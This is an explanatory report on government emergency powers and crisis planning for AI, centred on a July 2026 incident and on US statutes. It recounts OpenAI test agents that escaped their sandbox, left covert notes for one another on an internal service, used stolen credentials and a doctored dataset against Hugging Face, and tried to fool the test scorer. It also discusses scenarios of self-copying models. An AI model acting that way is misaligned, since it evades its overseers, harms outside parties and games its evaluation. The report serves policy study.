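# Standby emergency powers and contingency planning for AI crises

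## What standby powers and crisis plans are, and why AI has raised the question

Standby emergency powers are powers that a legislature enacts in ordinary times for officials to use only in a crisis. For example, a public health statute may let a minister close schools in an epidemic, and that power can go unused for decades. Contingency planning is the administrative preparation for a crisis, in which officials decide in advance who takes charge, whom they call and what they do first. Governments have long done both for floods, epidemics and wars. The question of whether they should do the same for artificial intelligence (AI) became pressing in July 2026, when AI systems under test at one company broke into another company's computers, and the company running the test took more than a week to notice.

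The emergencies people have in mind range from a criminal using AI to attack a power grid to loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable models. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. Running a trained model is called inference. "Shutting down" a model can therefore mean halting its training, halting inference, or locking away the weights so that nobody can restart it.

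A shutdown order is a government order to stop, suspend or restrict an AI system. The press calls the means of doing so a "kill switch", although an order does not have to stop the system completely. Graduated measures range from slowing a system or blocking some of its users to shutting it down.

### Four forms of preparation

A standby authority, or dormant power, is a power already in law that has no effect until a stated condition occurs or an official invokes it. The event or finding that must come first is called the trigger. The power may also have a sunset, a date on which the power, or an order under it, ends unless someone renews it. Standby powers allow a fast response because an official can sign an order on the day the trigger occurs, but the legislature has to decide on them without knowing what the emergency will look like.

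A reserve bill is emergency legislation that has been drafted but not enacted. A legislator can introduce it in a crisis, but it gives no one any power until it becomes law. Legislators can judge it against the facts of the actual emergency before they vote. However, they must be able to meet and vote, which may take longer than the emergency allows.

A response plan sets out in writing who decides and does what in an emergency. It relies on existing law and creates no new powers. The operational version of a plan is called a playbook. Officials look for gaps in a plan by holding a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis.

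A standing channel is a permanent arrangement, with named contacts and agreed rules, for passing urgent information between government and companies. It matters because officials cannot use a power or open a plan until they learn that something has happened, and with AI, a company usually holds the facts.

Public debate tends to conflate these things. "Kill switch" can mean a developer's technical ability to stop its model or an official's legal power to demand it, and a country can have either without the other. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want such switches have left unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and what would justify using them.

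### The argument for preparing early

The argument for drafting emergency powers and plans in advance is that an AI incident may be over before a legislature can assemble. Nobody knows when a serious incident will happen, so governments can't wait until just before one to start drafting. If none ever happens, the government will have lost some staff time.

Plans and contact lists have little downside, but this is true of an enacted power only while officials leave it unused. The objection to enacting one in advance is that officials may use it for other purposes, and the record of dormant powers gives reason to fear this.

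Officials who lack a dedicated power may still act by stretching an old one. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu pointed to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities had led the Commerce Department to restrict access to them. The department used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly to govern what leaves the country.

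### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) try to find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model took part in what followed. The research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest chronology, which begins well before July.

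The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them reach one internal service, Artifactory, which fetched packages from outside. In May agents began leaving notes for one another there, and on 26 May some of them used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet. The leaders of the response had not known that agents were using Artifactory as a shared message board, or had not seen why it mattered.

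The agents were driven by a set of tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack itself. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

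The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. They turned to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, because it seemed likely to hold material about the test. OpenAI and Hugging Face both first said the agents wanted to steal the solutions, but METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

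On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July a doctored dataset caused a Hugging Face server to disclose its secrets. About 44 hours later, by 00:50 on 13 July, agents had downloaded some of the company's private source code. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The harm to users was small, because the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test.

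Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using monitoring software that relies on language models to sort real warnings from noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. Staff then closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement, still without knowing whose model was behind the attack. When they tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, and they had to switch to a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Any government response plan should allow for this difficulty.

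OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. By then, OpenAI's agents were also attacking its internal network. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server name during its investigation. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

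Accounts differ on who deserves credit for discovering the breach. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had learned of the breach. The dates in OpenAI's later report fit the Reuters version, because Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July and OpenAI's decisive alert came three days later.

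What OpenAI told the government is harder to establish. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on the disclosure, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. But Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had sent OpenAI written questions, complained on 2 September that the company's reply did not name any law-enforcement body or other agency it had shared information with. California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025), so a filing would not necessarily become public.

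Hugging Face expelled the agents from its systems, and no government order stopped them. Activity on the message board had already begun to fall after many of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. OpenAI shut down the model in stages. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July it had locked down the weights and received reports that all work on the research model's family had stopped. On 25 July it halted all training and inference related to the model, and on 29 July it shut down one more saved version that its staff had since identified. Although OpenAI was willing to act and controlled the machines, it took ten days from the alert to complete these steps. Some of that time may reflect choice, since OpenAI widened the shutdown as it learned more, but officials who expect a shutdown to work like a single switch should take the delay into account.

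The incident supports the argument from speed, but it supports standby authority less than advocates might hope. Until 20 July nobody in government or at OpenAI had connected the attack to the system behind it, so officials had no one to send a shutdown order to. A standing channel might have helped sooner if Hugging Face had found the OpenAI server name early and reported it there. OpenAI had the authority to stop the tests when the alerts came on 27 June and 5 July, but it let them continue. A legal power to order a stop would have changed that only if someone outside the company had known about the alerts and understood them.

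OpenAI itself called the episode a "warning shot". Schneier, a security technologist, judged that it would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

### Public opinion in autumn 2026

A September 2026 Politico poll, cited by Klaassen and Frazier, found that six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half said that development should pause. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them.

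CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so these numbers shouldn't be read as demand for a shutdown power. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* now puts the figures at 61% and 44%, a gap that could make it harder to pass emergency legislation with votes from both parties.

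### What followed in 2026

The steps below are all American, and only the two bills amount to legislative drafting.

- **23 July:** Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems. The draft bears the date 13 July, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, so its authors were at work before the breach became public.
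- **3 August:** State attorneys general (2026) from 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records and demanded that it cease evaluations prompting its models to pursue advanced exploitation.
- **Early August:** The Trump administration met the leading developers to discuss a framework under which they would submit new models for government review 30 days before release. It chose not to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (2026).
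- **September:** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, which Klaassen and Frazier cite as a sign of alarm among lawmakers.

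## Choosing which AI emergencies to prepare for

No government can prepare for every AI emergency, so officials usually rank possible disasters by how likely they are and how much harm they would do, then plan for those at the top. In capability-based planning, planners instead collect a wide range of scenarios and ask which abilities a government would need in many of them.

Suppose a government is worried that an unreleased model will copy itself onto rented servers. An official who ranks risks must estimate the chance of this happening in the next few years, whereas a capability planner assumes that it happened today and asks who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power that agency would have to stop the servers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue that governments can answer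 the planner's questions now, even though experts' AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude.

### How Britain ranks risks

Britain keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version as the National Risk Register. For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version that is still plausible. Officials then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The lowest likelihood band is below 0.2% and the highest is above 25%, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

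Officials score a risk only if it passes a threshold. An undated Cabinet Office guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, requires a credible possibility that the event will occur within two years. In general this means at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers have the intent and the capability. Officials set a risk aside for later review if it falls short of the threshold or if there isn't enough evidence to assess it. The 2026 guide extends the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but keeps it at two for malicious threats.

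Mengesha and colleagues object that these limits exclude the novel, highly uncertain risks that advanced AI poses, but the numerical floor is probably not the main obstacle. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. A presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, reports that experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from the top risks at 7% to 22% within five years. Even 7% is more than a thousand times the British floor and would fall in the register's 5–25% band, where officials also place a future pandemic.

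Those estimates are too uncertain to support a ranking. According to the same presentation, experts thought each of the 24 risks had a more than 5% chance of proving catastrophic within five years, even with pragmatic mitigations. If the risks were independent, that would imply at least a 70% chance of at least one catastrophe by about 2030. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the figure, but nobody knows by how much. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton warned a House of Lords inquiry that Britain was likely to be poorly prepared for risks like these, whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

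How a risk is classified matters more than the minimum threshold. The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it with a separate method. Departments must show how chronic risks worsen sudden events, so AI appears in the risk register mainly as something that worsens other emergencies, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. A sudden crisis that starts with an AI system does not fit this arrangement well.

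### The influenza plan and COVID-19

A government can rank a risk correctly and still prepare for the wrong version of it. British officials had placed pandemic influenza in the highest tier of national risks since 2010. The 2017 register allowed for up to half the population falling ill with influenza and between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. For emerging infectious diseases, a category that included new coronaviruses, it allowed for several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) gives these figures and found the risk assessment biased against unlikely, high-impact events.

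Mengesha and colleagues blame the ineffective response on the influenza plan's failure to allow for people spreading the disease without symptoms. Officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice in 2016 and noted questions about quarantine, protective equipment and community sampling. But influenza dominated their planning, and in March 2020 Britain stopped community testing because it lacked capacity. Large-scale testing would have helped against either disease, so a planner who compared the two scenarios might have made it a high priority.

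The government has changed its method since then. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, and a review of the risk assessment is considering multiple scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. Officials also plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. But in November 2026 a Lords committee complained in *Are we ready?* (House of Lords, 2026) that most plans address a single emergency, not several at once or one that sets off another.

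Britain already does something close to capability-based planning through the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well the government could respond to its worst-case scenarios. In 2026 it covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged its findings. Mengesha and colleagues regard it as Britain's only current route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. But officials test capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from the existing worst cases, so the assessment can't show what an AI crisis would require unless someone adds acute AI scenarios.

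### Building a scenario library

Mengesha and colleagues, who worked in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, built a library of AI emergency scenarios. It covers four classes of threat: loss of control, biological threats, cyber threats and concentration of power, in which AI helps a person or group gain excessive control. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to match every combination of answers. Earlier work tended to cover one danger in depth, as the think tank RAND did for loss of control.

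| Threat class | The three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? Is access concentrated or widespread? |
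| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated or widespread? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations per class, so the four classes should yield 32 scenarios, although the paper reports both 28 and 29. Where several scenarios fit one combination, the team kept the most severe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would go in the cyber class as unintended, concentrated and autonomous.

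The grid is meant to stop planners from filling the library with whatever already worries them. In the 2000s, the US government built a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. If capabilities were scored by the number of scenarios in which they were useful, one useful only against terrorists could have scored 12, and one useful only in other disasters at most 3. The scenarios also kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed, so Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit a library at signposts agreed in advance.

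A grid doesn't remove bias, as they acknowledge. Someone still chooses the classes and questions, and a preference for severe scenarios tilts the library towards extreme events. They compared their scenarios with five possible worlds that the UK Government Office for Science described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of them, but the library as a whole suited the fast-moving "Take-off" world better than "Slow Burn".

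### Rating what a government can do

The team defines a capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means that a government can cut off a model that is in use. The full list has 65 such pairs. Raters judge each pair against each scenario, beginning with three yes-or-no gates:

- **Applicable (A):** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable (D):** a competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation.
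- **Necessary (N):** no realistic substitute exists, and the response fails without it.

Raters also score effectiveness (E) from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (a change in the course of the crisis). Externalities (X) run from 1 (the only downsides are the money and effort required) to 3 (the action does harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger). Each scenario has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human existence.

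Raters set a capability's timing at the earliest moment when the need has arisen, a good-faith government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. In the Hugging Face attack, a shutdown order would not have met these conditions until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

A government then picks a decision rule that reflects what it wants. The "no-regret" rule finds capabilities that help in many futures without doing severe harm. For a capability *c*, it counts the scenarios *s* that meet three conditions:

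No-regret(*c*) = |{*s* : A = 1 and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

The "insurance" rule looks for protection against the worst outcomes:

Insurance(*c*) = |{*s* : N = 1 and E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". Another rule, "decisive-only", counts scenarios where E = 3 and X ≤ 2. None of these formulas includes D, which shows whether the government must build the capability in advance.

### A worked example

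The ratings in this small matrix are invented. A dash means that the capability does not apply.

| Capability | Model copies itself across servers (S = 3) | AI-designed pathogen (S = 2) | Attack on a power grid (S = 1) | Small group seizes a government (S = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene × developers | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 1, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 1, X = 1 |
| Restore × infrastructure | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | – | N = 1, E = 3, X = 1 | – |
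| Cut off × computing power | N = 1, E = 3, X = 3 | – | N = 0, E = 2, X = 2 | N = 1, E = 3, X = 3 |

Convening developers passes the no-regret test in three scenarios and fails in the seizure of a government, where it achieves nothing. Cutting off computing power passes only in the grid attack, because its side effects are too severe in the other scenarios. Under the insurance rule, by contrast, cutting off computing power counts in two scenarios, the self-copying model and the seizure of a government.

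| Capability | No-regret | Insurance | Decisive-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convene × developers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Restore × infrastructure | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut off × computing power | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each rule ranks a different capability first, and a single judgment can change the results. If a rater lowered X for the cut-off from 3 to 2 in the self-copying scenario, the cut-off would tie with restoring infrastructure under both the no-regret and decisive-only rules.

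The insurance formula has no limit on externalities, so a shutdown can score well even if it does severe and lasting harm. Anyone who uses that score to argue for a standby authority must weigh the harm separately. They must also weigh the risk of abuse separately, because raters assume the government is acting in good faith when they decide at what point it would use the power, and X measures the damage from the action itself, not the chance that officials will use the power for something else.

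### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of outside experts. A complete matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells, each needing several raters. They say they consider the specific rankings tentative, and readers have reason to do the same.

Unlike in the invented example, most rules in the pilot ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top almost every time. If this held up in a larger study, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it will accept. But the rules agree partly because most of them share the condition E ≥ 2. Under the decisive-only rule, which requires E = 3, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios,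 while containing deployed models qualified in 32%, more than any other capability.

The pilot also suggests which emergencies governments would be least able to handle by improvising. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could put together on the spot was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats, where existing agencies could already do some of the work.

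Up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios. Read literally, this means that a government with only 11 of those 12 would still fail. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to start with coordination because it helps in every scenario, since in these scenarios coordination would achieve little until the other capabilities were in place. The result may partly reflect the yes-or-no gate, which doesn't allow for a response that partly works. It is still evidence against treating a shutdown power as a complete answer to loss of control.

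The strongest support for containment powers came from the most extreme scenarios. When Mengesha and colleagues took the capabilities required in existential scenarios and removed those also required in global catastrophes, only containment of computing power, models, deployments and infrastructure remained. How much a government should invest in containment therefore still depends on how seriously it takes existential scenarios. Leaving out probabilities does not remove this dependence, because when every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios implicitly sets the weights, as they concede.

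The method also cannot set a budget. It ranks capabilities only roughly, and officials still need some estimate of likelihood to compare an AI containment team with a flood barrier. It does not show when a government should act on a warning, or how much of each capability a particular country already has.

A scoring system is more useful for finding cheap first steps. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives similar advice without using a scoring system. It urges the US government to improve its awareness of AI developments, ability to change policy quickly and readiness for incidents, and to draw up contingency plans for AI risk scenarios. Governments can take both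 sets of steps without knowing which emergency will come first.

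## What existing United States emergency powers can and cannot reach

A US official in an AI emergency might need to find out what the developer knows, secure priority use of computing power, restrict who can use a model, shut the model down, or cut its network access. Congress wrote none of its main emergency statutes with AI in mind, so government lawyers would have to work with laws meant for wartime factories, foreign sanctions, radio stations and hurricanes.

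Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, examined whether these laws could support a permanent system for tracking and licensing advanced AI, and concluded that a complete system would need new legislation. A single emergency order might be easier to justify because it could apply to just one company for a few weeks, but an order to stop a model is far more drastic than a requirement to report on it.

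The table shows whether each of the main powers meets each of the five needs, based on the text of each law. "Arguable" means that government lawyers could make a serious case that the power meets the need, but no court has ruled on it.

| Power | Obtain information | Secure computing power | Restrict a model | Stop a model | Cut network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priority and allocation orders | No | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
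| Defense Production Act: information gathering | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Foreign threats only | No | Foreign threats only | Foreign threats only | Foreign threats only |
| Export controls | Partly | No | For foreign users | No | No |
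| Communications Act, section 706 | No | No | No | No | Wired networks only in war or threat of war |
| Stafford Act (disaster relief) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Supply-chain risk designation | No | No | Government use only | No | No |
| Court injunction | Limited | No | If someone is breaking a law | If someone is breaking a law | If someone is breaking a law |

Without a foreign threat, a war, a lawbreaker or a cooperative company, the official has firm emergency authority to meet only two of the five needs, information and computing power. Both authorities come from the Defense Production Act, most of which expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

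### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry towards military needs. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress renewed three of the Act's seven titles in 1953 and let the other four expire, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property. Requisition would have been the most direct way to take control of a data centre.

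The remaining titles serve "national defense", a term that now covers much more than the armed forces. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) traces how Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Emergency preparedness includes hazards from an "accidental or man-caused event". An AI system attacking a power grid would easily fit this definition, whether or not anyone intended the attack. An agent that has escaped its sandbox but has not yet harmed anyone is a harder case, and Mehra argues that the Act does not cover speculative future threats. The president can use the Act without declaring an emergency.

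Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers to compel companies. The most routine is the priority order, which the president can use to require a company to perform a government contract ahead of its other work (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Agencies regularly use these orders for defence purchases, including software and IT services. In an AI emergency, an agency could use one to rent cloud servers or buy time on a commercial model ahead of other customers.

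The agency might still not get what it needs, because the safety filters that hampered Hugging Face in July could block its requests too. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms led Rozenshtein to examine whether a model without its usage restrictions is the same product or a new one. He found the question open, though the breadth of the Act favors the government, but thought an order to retrain a model would look much more like a demand for a new product. An agency that expects to need an unfiltered model would do better to contract for one in advance.

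Allocation goes further by letting the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, who found that officials had barely used the power since Korea. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats allocation as an extraordinary tool that may be best kept for an emergency.

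Before using Title I of the Defense Production Act to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on Title I in general, but the statute requires them only for controls on the general market, so an order to one data centre might not need them.

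Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term may matter more to an executive. Section 707 shields companies from damages for what they do, or fail to do, in complying with an order, which would matter to a developer that cut off paying customers on government instructions.

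Title III of the Defense Production Act authorises loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things the country needs for its defence. In October 2026, for example, President Trump announced up to $150 million for refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Title III might also pay for secure data centres or spare computing capacity, but only well before a crisis.

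Title VII of the Defense Production Act contains several unrelated powers. Under section 705, the president can demand reports and records from any person and inspect premises and property, either to administer the Act or to study whether industry can support national defence. An official who already knew of an incident could use this power to question a developer, if the questions served one of those purposes. Title VII also lets the government maintain a volunteer pool of industry executives it can call into service, which could help an agency short of AI engineers.

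Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with government approval and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. AI developers and cloud providers could agree, for example, to all suspend a particular kind of agent if any of them detected it copying itself. Without the defence, a joint refusal to serve customers could expose them to lawsuits. The president must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, a story about munitions, quotes a memorandum of 11 June in which Trump used those words.

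An agreement takes time to set up because the attorney general must find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition, and federal officials must supervise the meetings. But section 708 is the only part of the Act that could support all five needs without a legal fight, because the companies would have consented.

### Whether the Act is in force

The Act is in force in early December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December. The U.S. Congress extended it from 30 September in section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a temporary spending law, without changing its other terms. The president signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

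This was the third short extension in a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025, revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September in the annual defence law. The Act had also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, throughout the Gulf War. Mehra notes that President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to reproduce some of the missing provisions.

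Four sections of the Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They include the liability shield, the voluntary agreements and the review of foreign investment. If Congress misses the December deadline, officials will lose priority orders, allocation, Title III funding and section 705, but they will still be able to approve agreements among companies. A response plan that relies on the Act needs a fallback in case those powers lapse.

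Another short extension would be unsurprising. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported on 23 November that Congress still had to settle its 2027 spending bills, the kind of legislation that included the last extension. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would renew the Act until September 2031, but as of August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. H.R. 7688 would also let the president use Title I only after declaring a national emergency or a natural disaster, or during a public health emergency. The president could still use Title I in an AI crisis by first declaring a national emergency over AI.

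Another source of information is at risk on the same date. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of the extensions, sets 11 December as the new expiry date for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data on cyber threats.

### The 2023 reporting requirement

The federal government has used the Act on AI developers once, to require them to report information. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could pose serious security risks. Until the department set its own definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold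 that no known model had then reached.

Companies had to report on their training runs and the measures they took to secure them, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. Commerce was collecting reports by 29 January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

The order did not name the section it relied on, but Bullock and colleagues infer from its wording that it was section 705. Commerce had mostly used that section to survey industries important to defence, and had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, also called the new requirement a survey, which placed it within the department's usual practice.

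Critics said the order went beyond what the Act allows. Mehra argued that the disclosures had no connection to producing, stockpiling or buying goods, and that the order dealt with dangers that had not materialised. Others objected that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought these public arguments legally dubious. The text of section 705 supports them on the emergency point, since it requires no emergency. Mehra's point about purpose is stronger, because section 705 ties the collection of information to the Act's aims.

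No court settled the matter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. Section 705 remained, so a president could impose a similar requirement again while the Act is in force.

A reporting requirement like the one in the 2023 order would have given officials only limited help in July 2026. The order covered training, security and test results, but did not clearly require a company to report that agents in a test had reached the internet. A new order could require companies to report such incidents, but they could report only those they had noticed and understood.

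### Can a statute built to compel production compel a halt?

The government's best argument rests on the wording of Title I of the Defense Production Act. A data centre is a facility, and running a model for customers is a service, so the president could allocate either on the condition that the model stays off. The Commerce Department's rules support this argument because they provide for allocation "directives", which can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using certain materials, services or facilities.

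During World War II, officials also used allocation powers to shut businesses down, and the Supreme Court accepted at least one form of this. The 1942 statute that gave President Roosevelt power to allocate materials used nearly the same words as the one Congress passed in 1950. In 1942, the War Production Board, which ran the industrial war effort, ordered most gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to mines producing metals the war required. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation. In *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), it upheld an order cutting off supplies to a fuel-oil dealer who broke the rationing rules.

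But the wartime orders halted some activities to supply others. Gold mining stopped because the country needed copper, and the dealer lost his oil because he was wasting scarce fuel. A dangerous model is not in short supply, and stopping it produces nothing. Commerce's rules allow allocation only when supply cannot meet defence needs or when priority orders would badly disrupt the civilian economy. Critics of the 2023 order complained that the Act "is about production… not restriction". That objection is much stronger against a shutdown under Title I than it was against collecting information, where it was weak.

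Recent case law also favours the companies. Under the major questions doctrine, courts doubt that Congress grants vast powers through ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. He accepts that the Defense Production Act clearly authorises some compulsion, but thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. A halt is far removed from such access. The companies could also point out that the Act once let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power expire.

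An official could narrow the gap by tying the halt to a real need for computing power. If agents were attacking hospitals, for example, federal defenders might need many servers to find and repair the flaw. An order diverting a cluster from the developer to the defenders would stop the model on those machines and would resemble the gold-mine order. A court might question the order's real purpose if the government didn't need the servers. The order would also leave the developer free to restart the model elsewhere, and it would not secure the model's weights.

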